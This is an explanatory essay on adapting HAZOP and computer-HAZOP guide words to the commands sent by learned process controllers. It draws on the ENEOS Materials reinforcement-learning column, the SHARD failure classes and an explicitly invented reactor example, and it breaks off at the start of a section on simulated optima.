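# HAZOP and computer-HAZOP guide words applied to the outputs of learned process controllers

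## What is a guide-word study, and what does a learned controller send to the plant?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured search for ways a plant could depart from its designers' intent. A team that knows the plant goes through the design section by section and combines short prompts, called guide words, with the quantities that matter in each section. For example, NO combined with flow gives "no flow", and MORE combined with pressure gives "high pressure". The team then asks what could cause each deviation and what would follow from it. Primatech's *HAZOP Fundamentals* (2018), a white paper from a process-safety consultancy, calls HAZOP the most commonly used method of process hazard analysis in the world.

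Chemical engineers built the method around pipes and vessels. Some of the valves on those pipes now move on commands from a learned controller, meaning one whose mapping from measurements to commands came out of fitting to data or out of trial and error, with no engineer writing it. The controller's output is the command it sends: a valve position, or a target for some simpler controller below it. Nothing stops a team from putting that output through the same questions as a pipe. But the answers depend on what exactly the method asks, and on what exactly the controller sends. (A HAZOP of an AI controller is a different undertaking from the use of AI tools to help a team write its HAZOPs, which is the subject of much of the current literature, including the review *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026).)

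### Where the method came from

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then a major British chemical company. In 1963 three people met three days a week for four months to go through the design of a new phenol plant. They started with a technique called critical examination, asking at each point what alternatives the designer had, but later looked for deviations instead. ICI used the resulting method in-house under the name "operability studies". The first paper in the open literature came out in 1974. The name HAZOP first appeared in a formal publication in 1983, in course notes by Trevor Kletz, ICI's former safety adviser.

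The general reference today is IEC 61882, an application guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The second edition, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), replaced the 2001 edition, and a standards catalogue still listed it as current in May 2026. It gives guidance across industries and leaves each industry's preferred practice to more specific documents. Its scope has long extended beyond piping, and the section under study can be a step in a procedure, a clause in a contract or an individual signal in a control system.

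### "No flow", from node to safeguard

For example, a pipe might carry a liquid raw material from a storage tank, through a pump, to a vessel. The team treats this pipe as one node, which is the section under examination (the standard's term is "part"). Nodes should be small enough that the team can say what each one is for, and smaller still where the system is complex or the risk is high.

A node's design intent is what the node is supposed to do. For the pipe, that might be to deliver only this material, at 5 to 6 cubic metres an hour and roughly the temperature of the tank. The IEC defines design intent as a "desired, or specified range of behaviour", so a flow that varies between 5 and 6 is not a deviation. The team does not check whether the intent is right during the study, although the study leader should confirm that it is before the work starts. Primatech adds that no universal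 standard specifies what a design intent must contain, and complains that teams often just pick parameters from a checklist. Stating the intent is harder when the controller learned its control law and nobody wrote it.

A parameter is a property to which the team applies a guide word: flow, temperature, pressure, composition. (Readers who go to the standard will find "property" or "characteristic" here. The 2001 edition had "element", which the IEC replaced in 2016.) Join a guide word to a parameter and the result is a deviation:

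guide word + parameter = deviation, so NO + flow = "no flow".

The team then looks for possible causes, such as an empty tank, a stopped pump or a valve left shut after maintenance. Next, it identifies the consequences. The vessel runs low, and if the material was one of two reactants, the mixture goes out of proportion. The team also lists safeguards, which are existing measures that would prevent or limit the harm, such as a low-flow alarm or an automatic shutdown. If these look inadequate, the team records a recommendation, though designing the remedy is not the main purpose of the meeting. The team then moves on to MORE flow, LESS flow and so on through the rest of the list.

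Beginners mix these categories up. Whether an event counts as a deviation or a cause depends on where the team has drawn the node. Primatech gives the example of a check valve, which lets liquid through in one direction only. If the team is studying a maintenance procedure with the step "replace check valve", applying REVERSE to that step gives the deviation "check valve installed backwards". If the team is studying the pipe, the backwards valve is a cause and the deviation is "no flow". Similarly, a controller's command to shut a valve is a deviation if the node is the controller's output, and a cause if the node is the pipe.

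### The eleven guide words

IEC 61882 gives seven basic guide words and four more for time and sequence. The table explains their general meanings in plain words, with an everyday plant example of each. The standard describes the last four only briefly, relating EARLY and LATE to clock time, and BEFORE and AFTER to order or sequence.

| Guide word | General meaning | Example in an ordinary plant |
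|---|---|---|
| NO (in full, NO OR NOT) | None of what the designer intended happens | No flow in a transfer line |
| MORE | A quantity is higher than intended | High pressure in a vessel |
| LESS | A quantity is lower than intended | Low temperature in a heater |
| AS WELL AS | The intended thing happens, and something else with it | A contaminant in the feed |
| PART OF | Only some of the intended thing happens | One component missing from a mixture |
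| REVERSE | The logical opposite happens | Backflow |
| OTHER THAN | Something else happens in place of the intended thing | The wrong material in the line |
| EARLY | It happens ahead of the intended clock time | Heating starts at 05:00, not 06:00 |
| LATE | It happens behind the intended clock time | Heating starts at 07:00 |
| BEFORE | It happens too soon in a sequence | Acid goes in ahead of the water |
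| AFTER | It happens too late in a sequence | The stirrer starts once the catalyst is already in |

MORE and LESS concern quantity, while AS WELL AS and PART OF concern kind. A chemical reaction that starts inside a pipe is therefore a case of AS WELL AS flow, and Primatech rejects MORE flow as a way to identify it. But the guide words can overlap. If the reaction takes place instead of the flow, OTHER THAN identifies it too. One pairing of guide word and parameter can also yield several deviations, since AS WELL AS flow can mean either foaming or a reaction.

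Guide words and parameters form a grid, but many of the combinations, such as "no temperature", are meaningless. The study leader normally picks out the meaningful ones in advance. The team can work through them one parameter or one guide word at a time, and in principle should reach the same findings either way.

IEC 61882 allows extra guide words if the team agrees on them before the examination begins, and engineers did later adapt the words to electronic signals. Primatech, however, claims in its paper that the standard words can generate any conceivable deviation, and warns that unnecessary additions cause confusion. The paper offers no proof of this strong claim, but the claim does put the burden on anyone proposing a new word to name a deviation that the standard words miss.

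### What a controller sends

Most control valves in a chemical plant sit in a feedback loop. An instrument measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target (the setpoint), and the controller moves a valve to close the gap. The usual controller is of the PID type, for proportional-integral-derivative. If $e$ is the gap between setpoint and measurement, the command is

$$u = K_p e + K_i \int e\,dt + K_d \frac{de}{dt}$$

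and an engineer chooses the three constants. Anyone who has the constants and the recent history of $e$ can work out by hand what the valve will do. These loops run in the plant's distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers behind the operators' screens. Many plants add a layer of advanced process control (APC) on top, which coordinates several loops, usually with the help of a mathematical model of the process.

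A learned controller can replace the formula and set the valve position directly. It reads a set of measurements and outputs a value such as "38% open". Apart from any limits the engineers have added, nothing in the control layer checks or restricts that output, so a wrong value puts the valve in the wrong position within seconds.

Engineers can also keep the PID loops and have the learned controller write their setpoints. It might set a feed target of 4.2 cubic metres an hour, and a conventional flow controller then finds the valve opening that delivers it. The loop's own tuning and limits smooth some errors, and the loop compensates for a sticky valve or a drop in supply pressure. But if the setpoint is wrong, the loop will still bring the plant accurately to the wrong flow.

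In a third arrangement, the learned part supplies the model inside an optimiser and issues no commands itself. The optimiser is a program that tries out candidate settings on a model of the plant and picks the one with the best predicted result. The chemical company Evonik has something close to this at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*. Its models combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates, draw on more than a million simulations run in advance, and recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything, though Evonik is developing automatic transfer to the control system. Even then, the learned part will output a prediction, which the optimiser will turn into a setting. Because the optimiser looks for the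 best predicted result, it tends to choose settings for which the model's predictions are too optimistic.

The parameter a team writes down depends on what the controller outputs. It is a valve position in one plant, a setpoint in another and a predicted temperature or purity in a third, so a phrase like "MORE output" has a different physical meaning in each.

### A learned controller in service: ENEOS Materials

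The direct arrangement has been running for years at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. The unit is a distillation column that purifies butadiene. It needs a steady liquid level for product quality, and it should use as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Two valves on the heating side control both, and Yokogawa, the project's control-system supplier, says the conventional controls could not handle disturbances such as the weather. Operators therefore adjusted the two valves by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

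Yokogawa replaced the operators' adjustments with an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually shifts toward the actions that score well. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the aim was for the AI to control "even the manipulated variables", the quantities a controller changes directly, which here are the valves. The "kernel" in the name suggests a method that works from the similarity between the present state and stored samples, and Yokogawa's announcement of the plant's formal adoption does not call it a neural network. The distinction makes little difference to a HAZOP of the output, because in either case nobody wrote the mapping from plant state to control action.

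The two companies introduced the controller in stages. They built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the controller there. Engineers reviewed its actions and sent it back for more training when its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear. For six months, operators read its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The companies let it control the valves only after that. Even then, Control Global reports, rule-based limits constrained it, the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks or shutdowns triggered by set conditions) stayed active, and operators could switch it off. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". In HAZOP terms all of these are safeguards, and they serve different purposes. A fixed limit catches a command that is too large or too small in any circumstances,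 but not one that is within the limits and wrong for the column's current state.

The first trial without manual takeover ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and Yokogawa (2022) announced it as a world first. Formal adoption followed in March 2023, after nearly a year of further operation in which outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam than under manual control. According to a footnote, this figure refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. At Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, Sakura said that the system had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, without problems related to the model. Those four years must include the trial, since formal adoption was in 2023.

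The record is good, but it comes entirely from the plant's owner and the supplier, and Yokogawa also sponsored the 2026 coverage. It shows that a learned controller can hold one well-chosen column steady for years with other protection in place. A HAZOP team also wants to know what the controller would command in a state it has never met, and the record gives little evidence of that. In its own definition of "autonomous control AI", Yokogawa claims only that such a system can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent".

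Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco have deployed several FKDPP agents on the acid gas removal unit of the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Engineer Live's *AI agency* reports preliminary results showing 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, with the plant's interlocks intact. In November 2026 Yokogawa announced a release of CENTUM, its distributed control system, "with AI Control and AI Estimation". Such functions are moving from special projects into the standard product, so HAZOP teams with no particular interest in machine learning can expect to find them on their drawings.

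### An invented reactor

Real deployments come without published worksheets, so a made-up plant has to carry the detailed examples. Everything about it is invented, including the numbers.

A reactor runs an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, at 80 °C. Coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. Every 10 seconds, a neural network reads the plant's instruments and sends two outputs, a position for the cooling valve, normally about 45% open, and a setpoint for the feed, which a conventional flow controller then follows. The reactor thus combines direct valve control with setpoint control. An independent protective function, called a trip, shuts the process down at 100 °C, whatever the network commands.

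If the cooling valve shuts completely, the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute. From 80 °C that leaves

$$\frac{100 - 80}{2} = 10 \text{ minutes}$$

before the trip acts, and in 10 minutes the network sends 60 pairs of commands. A single wrong command to shut the valve, corrected at the next cycle, warms the reactor by about a third of a degree, and nobody would notice. Sixty in a row stop the plant. (The constant rate is a simplification. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, so in a real vessel the second 10 degrees would go by faster than the first.)

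A conventional HAZOP of this reactor would probably take the coolant line as a node and soon reach "no flow". The team would list "controller closes valve" as a cause, along with a failed pump and a blocked strainer, and record "high-temperature trip" as the safeguard against it. For a PID controller that entry is usually enough, because the controller can close the valve in only a few familiar ways: a failed thermometer, a wrong setpoint, bad tuning, or a loop left in manual. For a network, the same entry covers every combination of measurements that maps to a closed valve, and the team cannot list them. To get any further, the team has to make the network's output the node and apply the guide words to the command itself.

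## How did engineers adapt the guide words to computer control?

ICI, where HAZOP began, used a procedure called CHAZOP (computer HAZOP) on every new computerised control it installed from 1988 onward, including programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and interlocks. Despite its name, ICI's CHAZOP was a checklist, according to Pumfrey's University of York doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (1999). A group inside the company kept a large database of incidents and accidents and turned it into questions about matters such as power supply and control of the code. Engineers answered the sections that applied to their project. Pumfrey thought the questions were too general to support an analysis of computer safety.

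ICI's CHAZOP, a checklist method, would not qualify as a HAZOP under the present IEC standard, which excludes what it calls "checklist HAZOP". Engineers now use the name CHAZOP more broadly, for a guide-word study of a computer-based control system. The difference matters for learned controllers because a checklist built from past incidents is good at finding repeats of known failures, and learned controllers have few past incidents to draw on.

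### Guide words for signals

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its first booklet on plant computers, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981, and guidelines on programmable electronic systems (PES, the general term for computers that control or protect machinery) in 1987 (Brazendale, 1995). In 1991 Andow wrote guidance for the HSE on HAZOP for computer-controlled plants. Pumfrey credits a 1992 paper by J. V. Earthy with first suggesting this use of HAZOP outside ICI, but seems to overlook Andow.

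Earthy wanted teams to start with the interfaces between the processor, its storage and its peripherals, then go through the data flow diagrams, which show what information passes between parts of a program. The paper contained no guide words, but it included a warning that such an analysis is valid only if the drawings match the system as built.

Burns and Pitblado went further in 1993 and proposed three related studies. A conventional HAZOP covers the plant. A more detailed one applies four guide words, NO, MORE, LESS and WRONG, to the signals and actions of the computer or PLC. A human-factors study uses its own guide words for deviations in information and in people's actions. Pumfrey, whose summary this follows, complains that the paper does not make clear whether the team should examine signals inside the computer or only those that cross its boundary. The paper calls for documents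 that include ladder diagrams, the drawings in which engineers write PLC programs. This suggests a detailed internal study, but Burns and Pitblado meant the method for the early stages of a project, before those diagrams exist.

The new word, WRONG, replaces AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE and OTHER THAN. It adds no deviation that OTHER THAN doesn't already cover, but it shortens the list, so the team has fewer prompts to work through and must do more of the thinking itself. The shortened list of four words has none for time, so a correct command that arrives two minutes late would have to go under WRONG, if the team thought of it.

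Cambridge Consultants, an engineering consultancy, produced a more specific version, described by Chudleigh. It starts from data flow diagrams and uses a table that matches guide words to parameters. Teams apply the words to the processes that handle the data as well as to the flows between them. Fencott and Hebbron instead used "response threads", lists of what the system must do in response to an event. They concentrated on finding the right "property words" to describe each response, then classified guide words for each property word. In both versions, most of the work is choosing the parameter. Once a team has decided to examine a signal's timing or completeness, most of the deviations are not hard to find.

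These proposals came largely from reasoning about what computers might do. In *The Integration of Hazard Evaluation Procedures and Requirements Engineering*, Broomfield (1997) instead analysed more than 300 computer-related incidents and used them to select and modify existing safety techniques, including HAZOP. Broomfield tried the resulting method on a printing machine and on the disinfection system of a water treatment plant, but admits that nobody has proved the framework complete. Broomfield also notes that a computer contains no hazards in itself but controls, or fails to control, equipment that does, which helps to establish where to search for hazards.

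### The defence standard

In the mid-1990s the UK Ministry of Defence published a draft of Defence Standard 00-56, its safety management standard. The draft named HAZOP for the first time as a technique that the Ministry could require on defence projects. Contractors had no suitable guidance on how to apply HAZOP to computers, so the Ministry set up a panel from the military and associated industries, and later contracted Cambridge Consultants to write the guidance.

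The result was Defence Standard 00-58, *HAZOP Studies on Systems Containing Programmable Electronics*. The UK Ministry of Defence released an interim issue in 1994 and published the full requirements on 26 July 1996. Despite the title, the ministry described the document as a guide to HAZOP studies of any system. A second issue came out in 2000, and a standards catalogue lists its guidance volume as superseded in December 2004.

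The interim issue has one chapter on attributes (the Ministry's word for parameters), one on guide words, and one on how to interpret combinations of the two. Giving the combinations their own chapter was sensible because MORE applied to a signal's value and MORE applied to its frequency are different failures with different causes, and a list of general meanings does not distinguish them.

### Failure classes

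While the Ministry's panel was at work, Pumfrey and colleagues at York were developing SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a method closely related to HAZOP. They doubted that engineers could apply the process guide words to software as confidently, because chemical engineers had about thirty years of practice interpreting phrases like "more flow" and software engineers had no comparable experience. So the York group took its prompts from research on how computer systems fail.

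That research treats each output as a service, meaning a particular value delivered within a particular time interval. Suppose the intended command has value $v^*$ and is due between $t_1$ and $t_2$. SHARD's six original classes are then as follows.

- **Omission:** no command arrives.
- **Commission:** a command arrives when a correctly working system would have sent none.
- **Early:** the command arrives before $t_1$.
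- **Late:** the command arrives after $t_2$.
- **Coarse wrong value:** the value differs from $v^*$, and the receiver can detect that it is wrong.
- **Subtle wrong value:** the value differs from $v^*$, and the receiver cannot detect it.

Bondavalli and Simoncini distinguished the coarse and subtle classes, and the York group added commission. The classes overlap. Ezhilchelvan and Shrivastava, who proposed a rival scheme, pointed out that an omission is also a command that arrives infinitely late or has a null value.

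The invented reactor shows why it is useful to divide wrong values into coarse and subtle ones. Its cooling valve normally sits about 45% open. A command of 140% is a coarse error, which a simple range check will reject because no valve opens that far. A command of 30% is a subtle error, because it might be right in some other state of the plant. If we assume that cooling is proportional to the valve opening, 30% removes two-thirds of the heat that 45% does. The reactor then warms at about 0.67 °C a minute, a third of the rate with the valve shut, and takes 30 minutes to climb from 80 °C to the trip at 100 °C. All 180 commands that the network sends in that time pass the range check.

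(SHARD would count those 180 commands as 180 separate failures. It treats each transmission as a service of its own, and a run of bad ones as a sequence of individual events. That bookkeeping suits a program that now and then drops a message. It is awkward for a controller whose typical fault may be to go on sending the same slightly wrong value.)

The York group's first idea was to refine the classes into precise prompts for each type of data. For a measured value that a program reads from an instrument, for example, "coarse" became "out of range" and "subtle" became "incorrect in range". For a value that a program writes to a device, the table has "incorrect" under subtle and "not applicable" under coarse, presumably because the device will act on whatever it receives. That reasoning fits valves well, since a valve can't tell whether the value it receives is correct and any error has to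 be detected elsewhere.

The refined table did badly in its main trial, on an avionics subsystem that handled testing and maintenance data. A team of engineers spent much of its time arguing over the words and revising them, and then had to go back over finished pages. It completed seven data flows in two days. Afterwards, the team members said they would have preferred the six plain classes. They also thought the traditional HAZOP guide words were less relevant to software, and probably more laborious because there are more of them. Pumfrey concluded that guide words work mainly as "discussion starters", and that a team should be free to interpret them in new ways.

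This is one of the few pieces of direct evidence on whether computer systems need their own guide words, but it is limited. It records the opinion of one team, which did not try the traditional words on the same system. Several team members already knew the system from an earlier hazard analysis. Still, the study confirmed a suspected hazard that the earlier analysis had not described. Pumfrey acknowledges that a fair trial would need the same people to apply both methods, and that they would carry what they learned from one into the other. At the time of the thesis, no company had used SHARD on a live project.

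The avionics team also had trouble with the coarse and subtle classes, because it could not always tell whether it was discussing an error that could in principle be detected or one that the design actually detected. A later study, of a computer-assisted braking system, showed that detectability matters for more than wrong values, since a missing or late command may also go unnoticed. The York group therefore concluded that detectability belonged in a worksheet column, where the team would record for each deviation whether detection was possible and what detection the design contained. That left a single class for wrong values and five prompts in total: omission, commission, early, late and wrong value.

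In the same braking study, two researchers who put in about 300 hours found it best to start from the outputs and work backwards. The computer can do harm only through its outputs, so if an output has no hazardous deviation, the team can skip everything inside the computer that serves only that output. Defence Standard 00-58 recommended working from inputs to outputs, which requires a team to trace every input deviation through the whole system before learning whether it matters. The York approach suits learned controllers because a team can at least describe their outputs.

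### What is in the international standard

The IEC drew on this period when it wrote IEC 61882, though it did not adopt the software vocabulary. In the 2001 edition, it used "material" in a general sense that includes data and software, and its worked examples included automatic train protection equipment and a control system for a piezo valve. The 2016 edition keeps both examples. Applying the ordinary guide words to a control signal is therefore consistent with the standard.

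Both editions contain a table of example deviations and their guide words. The table below is a working translation of the guide words' general meanings into terms for signals. It lists the nearest failure class beside each word and does not use the IEC's wording.

| Guide word | In a process | For a signal | Nearest failure class |
|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No flow | No signal arrives | Omission |
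| MORE | Flow too high | Value too high, or signals too frequent | Wrong value, or commission |
| LESS | Flow too low | Value too low, or signals too infrequent | Wrong value, or omission |
| AS WELL AS | A contaminant in the line | A spurious signal alongside the right one | Commission |
| PART OF | One component missing | An incomplete message | Omission, or wrong value |
| REVERSE | Backflow | The opposite command, such as "close" for "open" | Wrong value |
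| OTHER THAN | The wrong material | A different signal from the intended one | Wrong value |
| EARLY | Heating starts too soon by the clock | The signal arrives too soon by the clock | Early |
| LATE | Heating starts too late by the clock | The signal arrives too late by the clock | Late |
| BEFORE | A step comes too soon in the sequence | The signal comes too soon in the sequence | Early |
| AFTER | A step comes too late in the sequence | The signal comes too late in the sequence | Late |

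Every guide word roughly matches a failure class, and every failure class has at least one guide word. At this level of generality, any failure that engineers find with one list they could also find with the other. The lists differ in how finely they divide failures. The guide words separate values that are too high from those that are too low, which is important for a cooling valve, while the failure classes group both as wrong values. The failure classes have a specific term for an unwanted command, which a HAZOP team has to identify using AS WELL AS or MORE.

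REVERSE is the guide word whose relevance is in doubt, because engineers often report that the IEC's table marks it as normally not relevant to data. A team should check the standard itself before dropping the word. Even if the report is right, the table gives examples and doesn't forbid using REVERSE. The remark may mean only that data cannot flow backwards on a one-way link, and a command sent over that link can still be the opposite of the one intended.

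The 2016 edition of the IEC standard is less strict about which guide words a study uses. The 2001 edition covered studies that use "the specific set of guide words defined in this standard". The 2016 scope mentions only studies "using guide words", and the headings of the two guide-word tables now begin "Example of". For computer-based systems, the 2001 text said that studies usually examine information rather than material. The 2016 text instead lists communication, interfaces and data processing as the likely characteristics of each part. This helps a team choose parameters a little more, because it separates what a controller computes from how the result is transmitted.

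Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017) finds that most of the changes in the second edition were already normal practice in process plants, so the revision changed little there. Two of the additions are somewhat relevant to learned controllers. The IEC now tells companies to review existing studies at regular intervals in case the design intent has changed. It also acknowledges that in a highly interlinked system a team may fail to follow a deviation through every eventuality, and that a more rigorous analysis of events may then be necessary.

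The remaining extensions come from CHAZOP or software practice and are not in the standard: ICI's checklist, the word WRONG, Fencott and Hebbron's property words, and omission and commission as prompts. A team can adopt any of these words as agreed additions and still comply with the standard, but it should not cite the IEC as their source.

### Where a trained network falls

Process-automation engineers sometimes divide the examination of a computer by layer. The CHAZOP covers the hardware, the input and output connections, and the system software, which consists of the operating system and the supplier's standard control package. A later study covers the application software, which engineers write for the particular plant. This order is practical because engineers usually choose the hardware well before anyone has written the plant's own logic. It also avoids the problem in Burns and Pitblado's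 plan, where an early study depends on documents that come late in the project.

However, application software is hard to analyse separately from the hardware and operating system beneath it, as Pumfrey had assumed a team could do. The braking system had three redundant processors that voted on critical information, and some of its safety features depended on altering the timing of tasks, so many of the causes of a dangerous output lay below the application. As a compromise, Pumfrey recorded the hardware and scheduling causes as fully as possible, without tracing them further, and passed them on to other analyses.

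A trained network falls on both sides of this division. The program that runs the network's arithmetic is general-purpose software, and the ordinary CHAZOP questions apply to it. What does the valve do if the processor fails to finish within the 10-second cycle? What if an input card freezes and the network keeps receiving the same temperature? Who can replace the file of network weights (the numbers fixed in training), and would anyone notice an old version? The last question closely resembles those about control of code on ICI's checklist.

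The weights themselves belong with the application software because they are specific to one plant, arrive late, and determine what the valve does. But methods for studying application software assume that somebody can read it. In software fault tree analysis, for example, which Leveson and Harvey introduced in 1983, the analyst starts with a dangerous output, finds the program statement that produces it, and works backwards through each assignment, loop and if-then clause to establish what must have been true for the program to get there. If two of the required conditions contradict each other, that branch is impossible and the analyst prunes it. If no branches remain, the program cannot produce the output. The method worked on a program of about 1,250 lines, although Pumfrey calls the notation cumbersome, and Leveson thought the method practical only where a small proportion of the code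 is critical.

Suppose the reactor's network is a small one that reads 20 instruments and passes the readings through two layers of 64 units each. It contains about 5,600 weights, and nearly all of them affect the cooling-valve command. No engineer wrote any conditions into it, so the analyst has no "if the temperature is below 75 °C" to compare with another condition and no natural place to prune. Earthy's warning also applies here, because a diagram of the 20 inputs and two outputs may match the system perfectly and still not show when the valve will close.

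Retraining adds another difficulty. In the braking study, the analysts continued their work while assuming design changes that nobody had yet made, so their results matched no version of the design. Pumfrey concluded that an analysis must belong to one identifiable, frozen version. For a network, this means one set of weights. If the plant's owner retrains the controller on new data, the part that the later study examined changes, even though the drawings, the wiring and the software that runs the network may all stay the same.

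So the network goes into the later study, but the team can examine only its commands. The team can apply both the failure classes and the guide words to these commands, and can detect omitted or late ones with little more than a clock. To detect a wrong value, it needs the correct value, $v^*$, which a PID loop's formula supplies, but the only calculation available for the network is the network itself.

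## What counts as a deviation when nobody wrote the control law?

A team can't call a valve opening too large until it has agreed on how large the opening should have been. MORE and LESS are explicit comparisons, but the other guide words need a reference too. In a PID loop, the setpoint and formula provide that reference.

A learned controller has an objective and some data instead. In reinforcement learning the objective is normally a sum of future rewards, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes in the standard form

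$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(x_t, \pi(x_t))\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the plant at step $t$, $\pi$ is the controller, $r$ is the reward for sending that command in that state, and $\gamma$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training searches for the $\pi$ with the highest $J$. Engineers chose $r$, so the formula does contain an intention, but only about whole runs of the plant. The only valve position it defines as correct at 84 °C is whichever one begins the best-scoring run. If the network learned by copying recorded commands, the intention is whatever the people responsible for those commands had in mind, which may be even harder to recover.

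The team therefore has to choose a standard for the intended output before it starts. The plausible candidates are safe bounds for each plant state, the output of the controller the network replaced, the recorded actions of operators, and the optimum found in simulation.

### The same command by four standards

Suppose the invented reactor, which has a target of 80 °C and a trip at 100 °C, has drifted up to 84 °C, and the network sets the cooling valve to 50% open. The safe minimum opening at this temperature is 40%. The old PID controller would have set it to 60%, operators in the same situation set it to 55%, and the best opening in the simulator is 48%.

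If cooling is again proportional to the valve opening, and a 45% opening just balances the heat of the reaction, an opening of $u$ per cent changes the temperature by $2(45-u)/45$ degrees a minute. We can use this formula to work out how each standard would affect the plant.

| Standard | Intended opening | Effect of holding that opening | The network's 50% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bounds | 40% or more | At 40%, the reactor warms and trips after 72 minutes | No deviation |
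| Old controller | 60% | Back at 80 °C in 6 minutes | LESS, by 10 points |
| Operators | 55% | Back at 80 °C in 9 minutes | LESS, by 5 points |
| Simulated optimum | 48% | Back at 80 °C in 30 minutes | MORE, by 2 points |

At the network's own 50%, the reactor is back at 80 °C in 18 minutes. The plant and the command are the same in every row, yet one team would study too little cooling, another would study too much, and a third would find no deviation and move on. The result also depends on the tolerance. Since the IEC allows a design intent to be a range, a team might accept anything within 5 points of the intended value, and then only the old controller's row would still show a deviation.

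Kurd and Kelly (2003), in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, left the same choice open. They proposed four criteria that a network should meet before it takes on a safety-critical role:

- It performs the intended mapping from inputs to outputs.
- Its behaviour stays predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil a response that was already correct.
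- It tolerates faults in its inputs. (They regarded this one as optional, depending on the application.)
- It creates no hazardous outputs, however bad the inputs are.

Kurd and Kelly defined a hazardous output as one "outside a specified set or target function", and whether an output counts as hazardous can depend on which of the two is used. If the specified set is every opening from 40% up, the network's 50% is harmless. But if the target function gives 48% at 84 °C, then 50% is strictly speaking hazardous, which is absurd for a difference of two percentage points. Kurd and Kelly allowed a network to represent only part of the target function, provided that analysts have identified and mitigated all the hazards for that part. They thought this was more realistic because it may be impossible to show that a network has captured the whole function. Their paper sets out criteria but does not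 explain how to write down the set or the function.

### Safe bounds for each state

Work on safe reinforcement learning often states safety as a condition on every state, $h(x) \le 0$, where engineers choose $h$ to be positive exactly in the unsafe states. For the reactor, $h$ could be the temperature minus 100. This condition limits the plant's state, but a HAZOP of the controller's output needs a limit on the command, so someone has to derive the command limit from the state limit.

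The 40% might come about like this. The engineers decide that if the network sends a poor command and keeps sending it, the operators should have at least an hour before the trip acts. At temperature $T$, the reactor may then warm by no more than $(100-T)/60$ degrees a minute, which gives a minimum opening of

$$u_{\min}(T) = 45\left(1 - \frac{100-T}{120}\right)$$

At 84 °C this is 39%, and the engineers round it up to 40%.

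A different assumption gives a very different bound. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts a controller as verified safe in a given state if, whatever it does there, a fallback controller can still keep the system safe starting from any state that could follow. By that definition, the minimum valve opening at 84 °C would be 0%, because one cycle without coolant barely warms the reactor and a fallback that then opened the valve fully would easily bring it back. The definition is sound, but it relies on a fallback taking over at the next cycle. The invented reactor has no fallback except its trip, and a network that makes a mistake in one state will probably make it again ten seconds later in a nearly identical one, so the one-hour bound is the better choice for this plant.

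The great merit of safe bounds is that they relate directly to harm. They do not penalise the network for behaving differently from its predecessor, which is presumably why the owner bought it. Against this, bounds loose enough to be fair can let through a great deal of bad control. A network that always sent exactly $u_{\min}$ would have the reactor at 94 °C after an hour and would never quite trip it. All 360 of its commands would pass, while the product might well be ruined. (The example also leaves out an upper bound, which a real study would need, because an overcooled reactor can accumulate unreacted feed that later reacts all at once.)

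The reactor's "state" also includes the condition of its cooling jacket. If a deposit in the jacket cuts heat transfer by a fifth, the valve has to be 56% open to hold the temperature steady, and the one-hour minimum at 84 °C rises from 39% to 49%. At the 50% opening the network commands, the reactor now warms slowly instead of cooling. No instrument measures the deposit directly, so a team that calculated its bounds for a clean jacket will accept commands it should reject.

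### The old controller and the operators

The replaced controller is the easiest standard to obtain. Its control law is on file, it has been in service for years, and engineers can run it in the background on live measurements and log the outputs it would have sent. It even handles the fouled jacket, because the integral term of a PID loop keeps opening the valve while the reactor is too hot.

The integral term also causes trouble once the old controller no longer runs the plant. Suppose the network holds the reactor at 81 °C to save coolant. The PID controller in the background registers a constant one-degree error, keeps adding to its command, and eventually calls for a fully open valve. From then on the worksheet has LESS on every line, for reasons that have nothing to do with the network. Engineers can reset the integral term before each comparison, but then they are comparing the network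 with a controller that never ran the plant.

A more basic objection is that conventional software's output can't define correct behavior for a neural network meant to improve on it, because every improvement would count as a deviation. Kurd and Kelly wanted engineers to use neural networks only in such cases, where conventional software cannot provide the desired advantages. Sometimes there was no earlier automatic controller to compare against, as at the ENEOS Materials column, where the learned controller took over from operators.

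The team could instead use operators' records as the standard. These come from the real plant, with its sticky valves, changing weather and variable feed, and they contain knowledge that nobody put into a model. But an operator who adjusts a valve every 15 minutes does not supply an intended value for each 10-second cycle. Operators also disagree. If the day shift chose 50% at 84 °C and the night shift chose 60%, the average of 55% is a command that neither shift chose. The records also contain little data near 95 °C, where the team most needs it, because good operators rarely let the reactor get that hot.

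Operators' recorded actions may also be wrong. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that people often struggle to make decisions about safety and suggest, without testing this, that a learned system might do better in most situations. That possibility is a reason to investigate a difference between the controller's actions and the operators' before calling it an error.

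### The optimum in simulation

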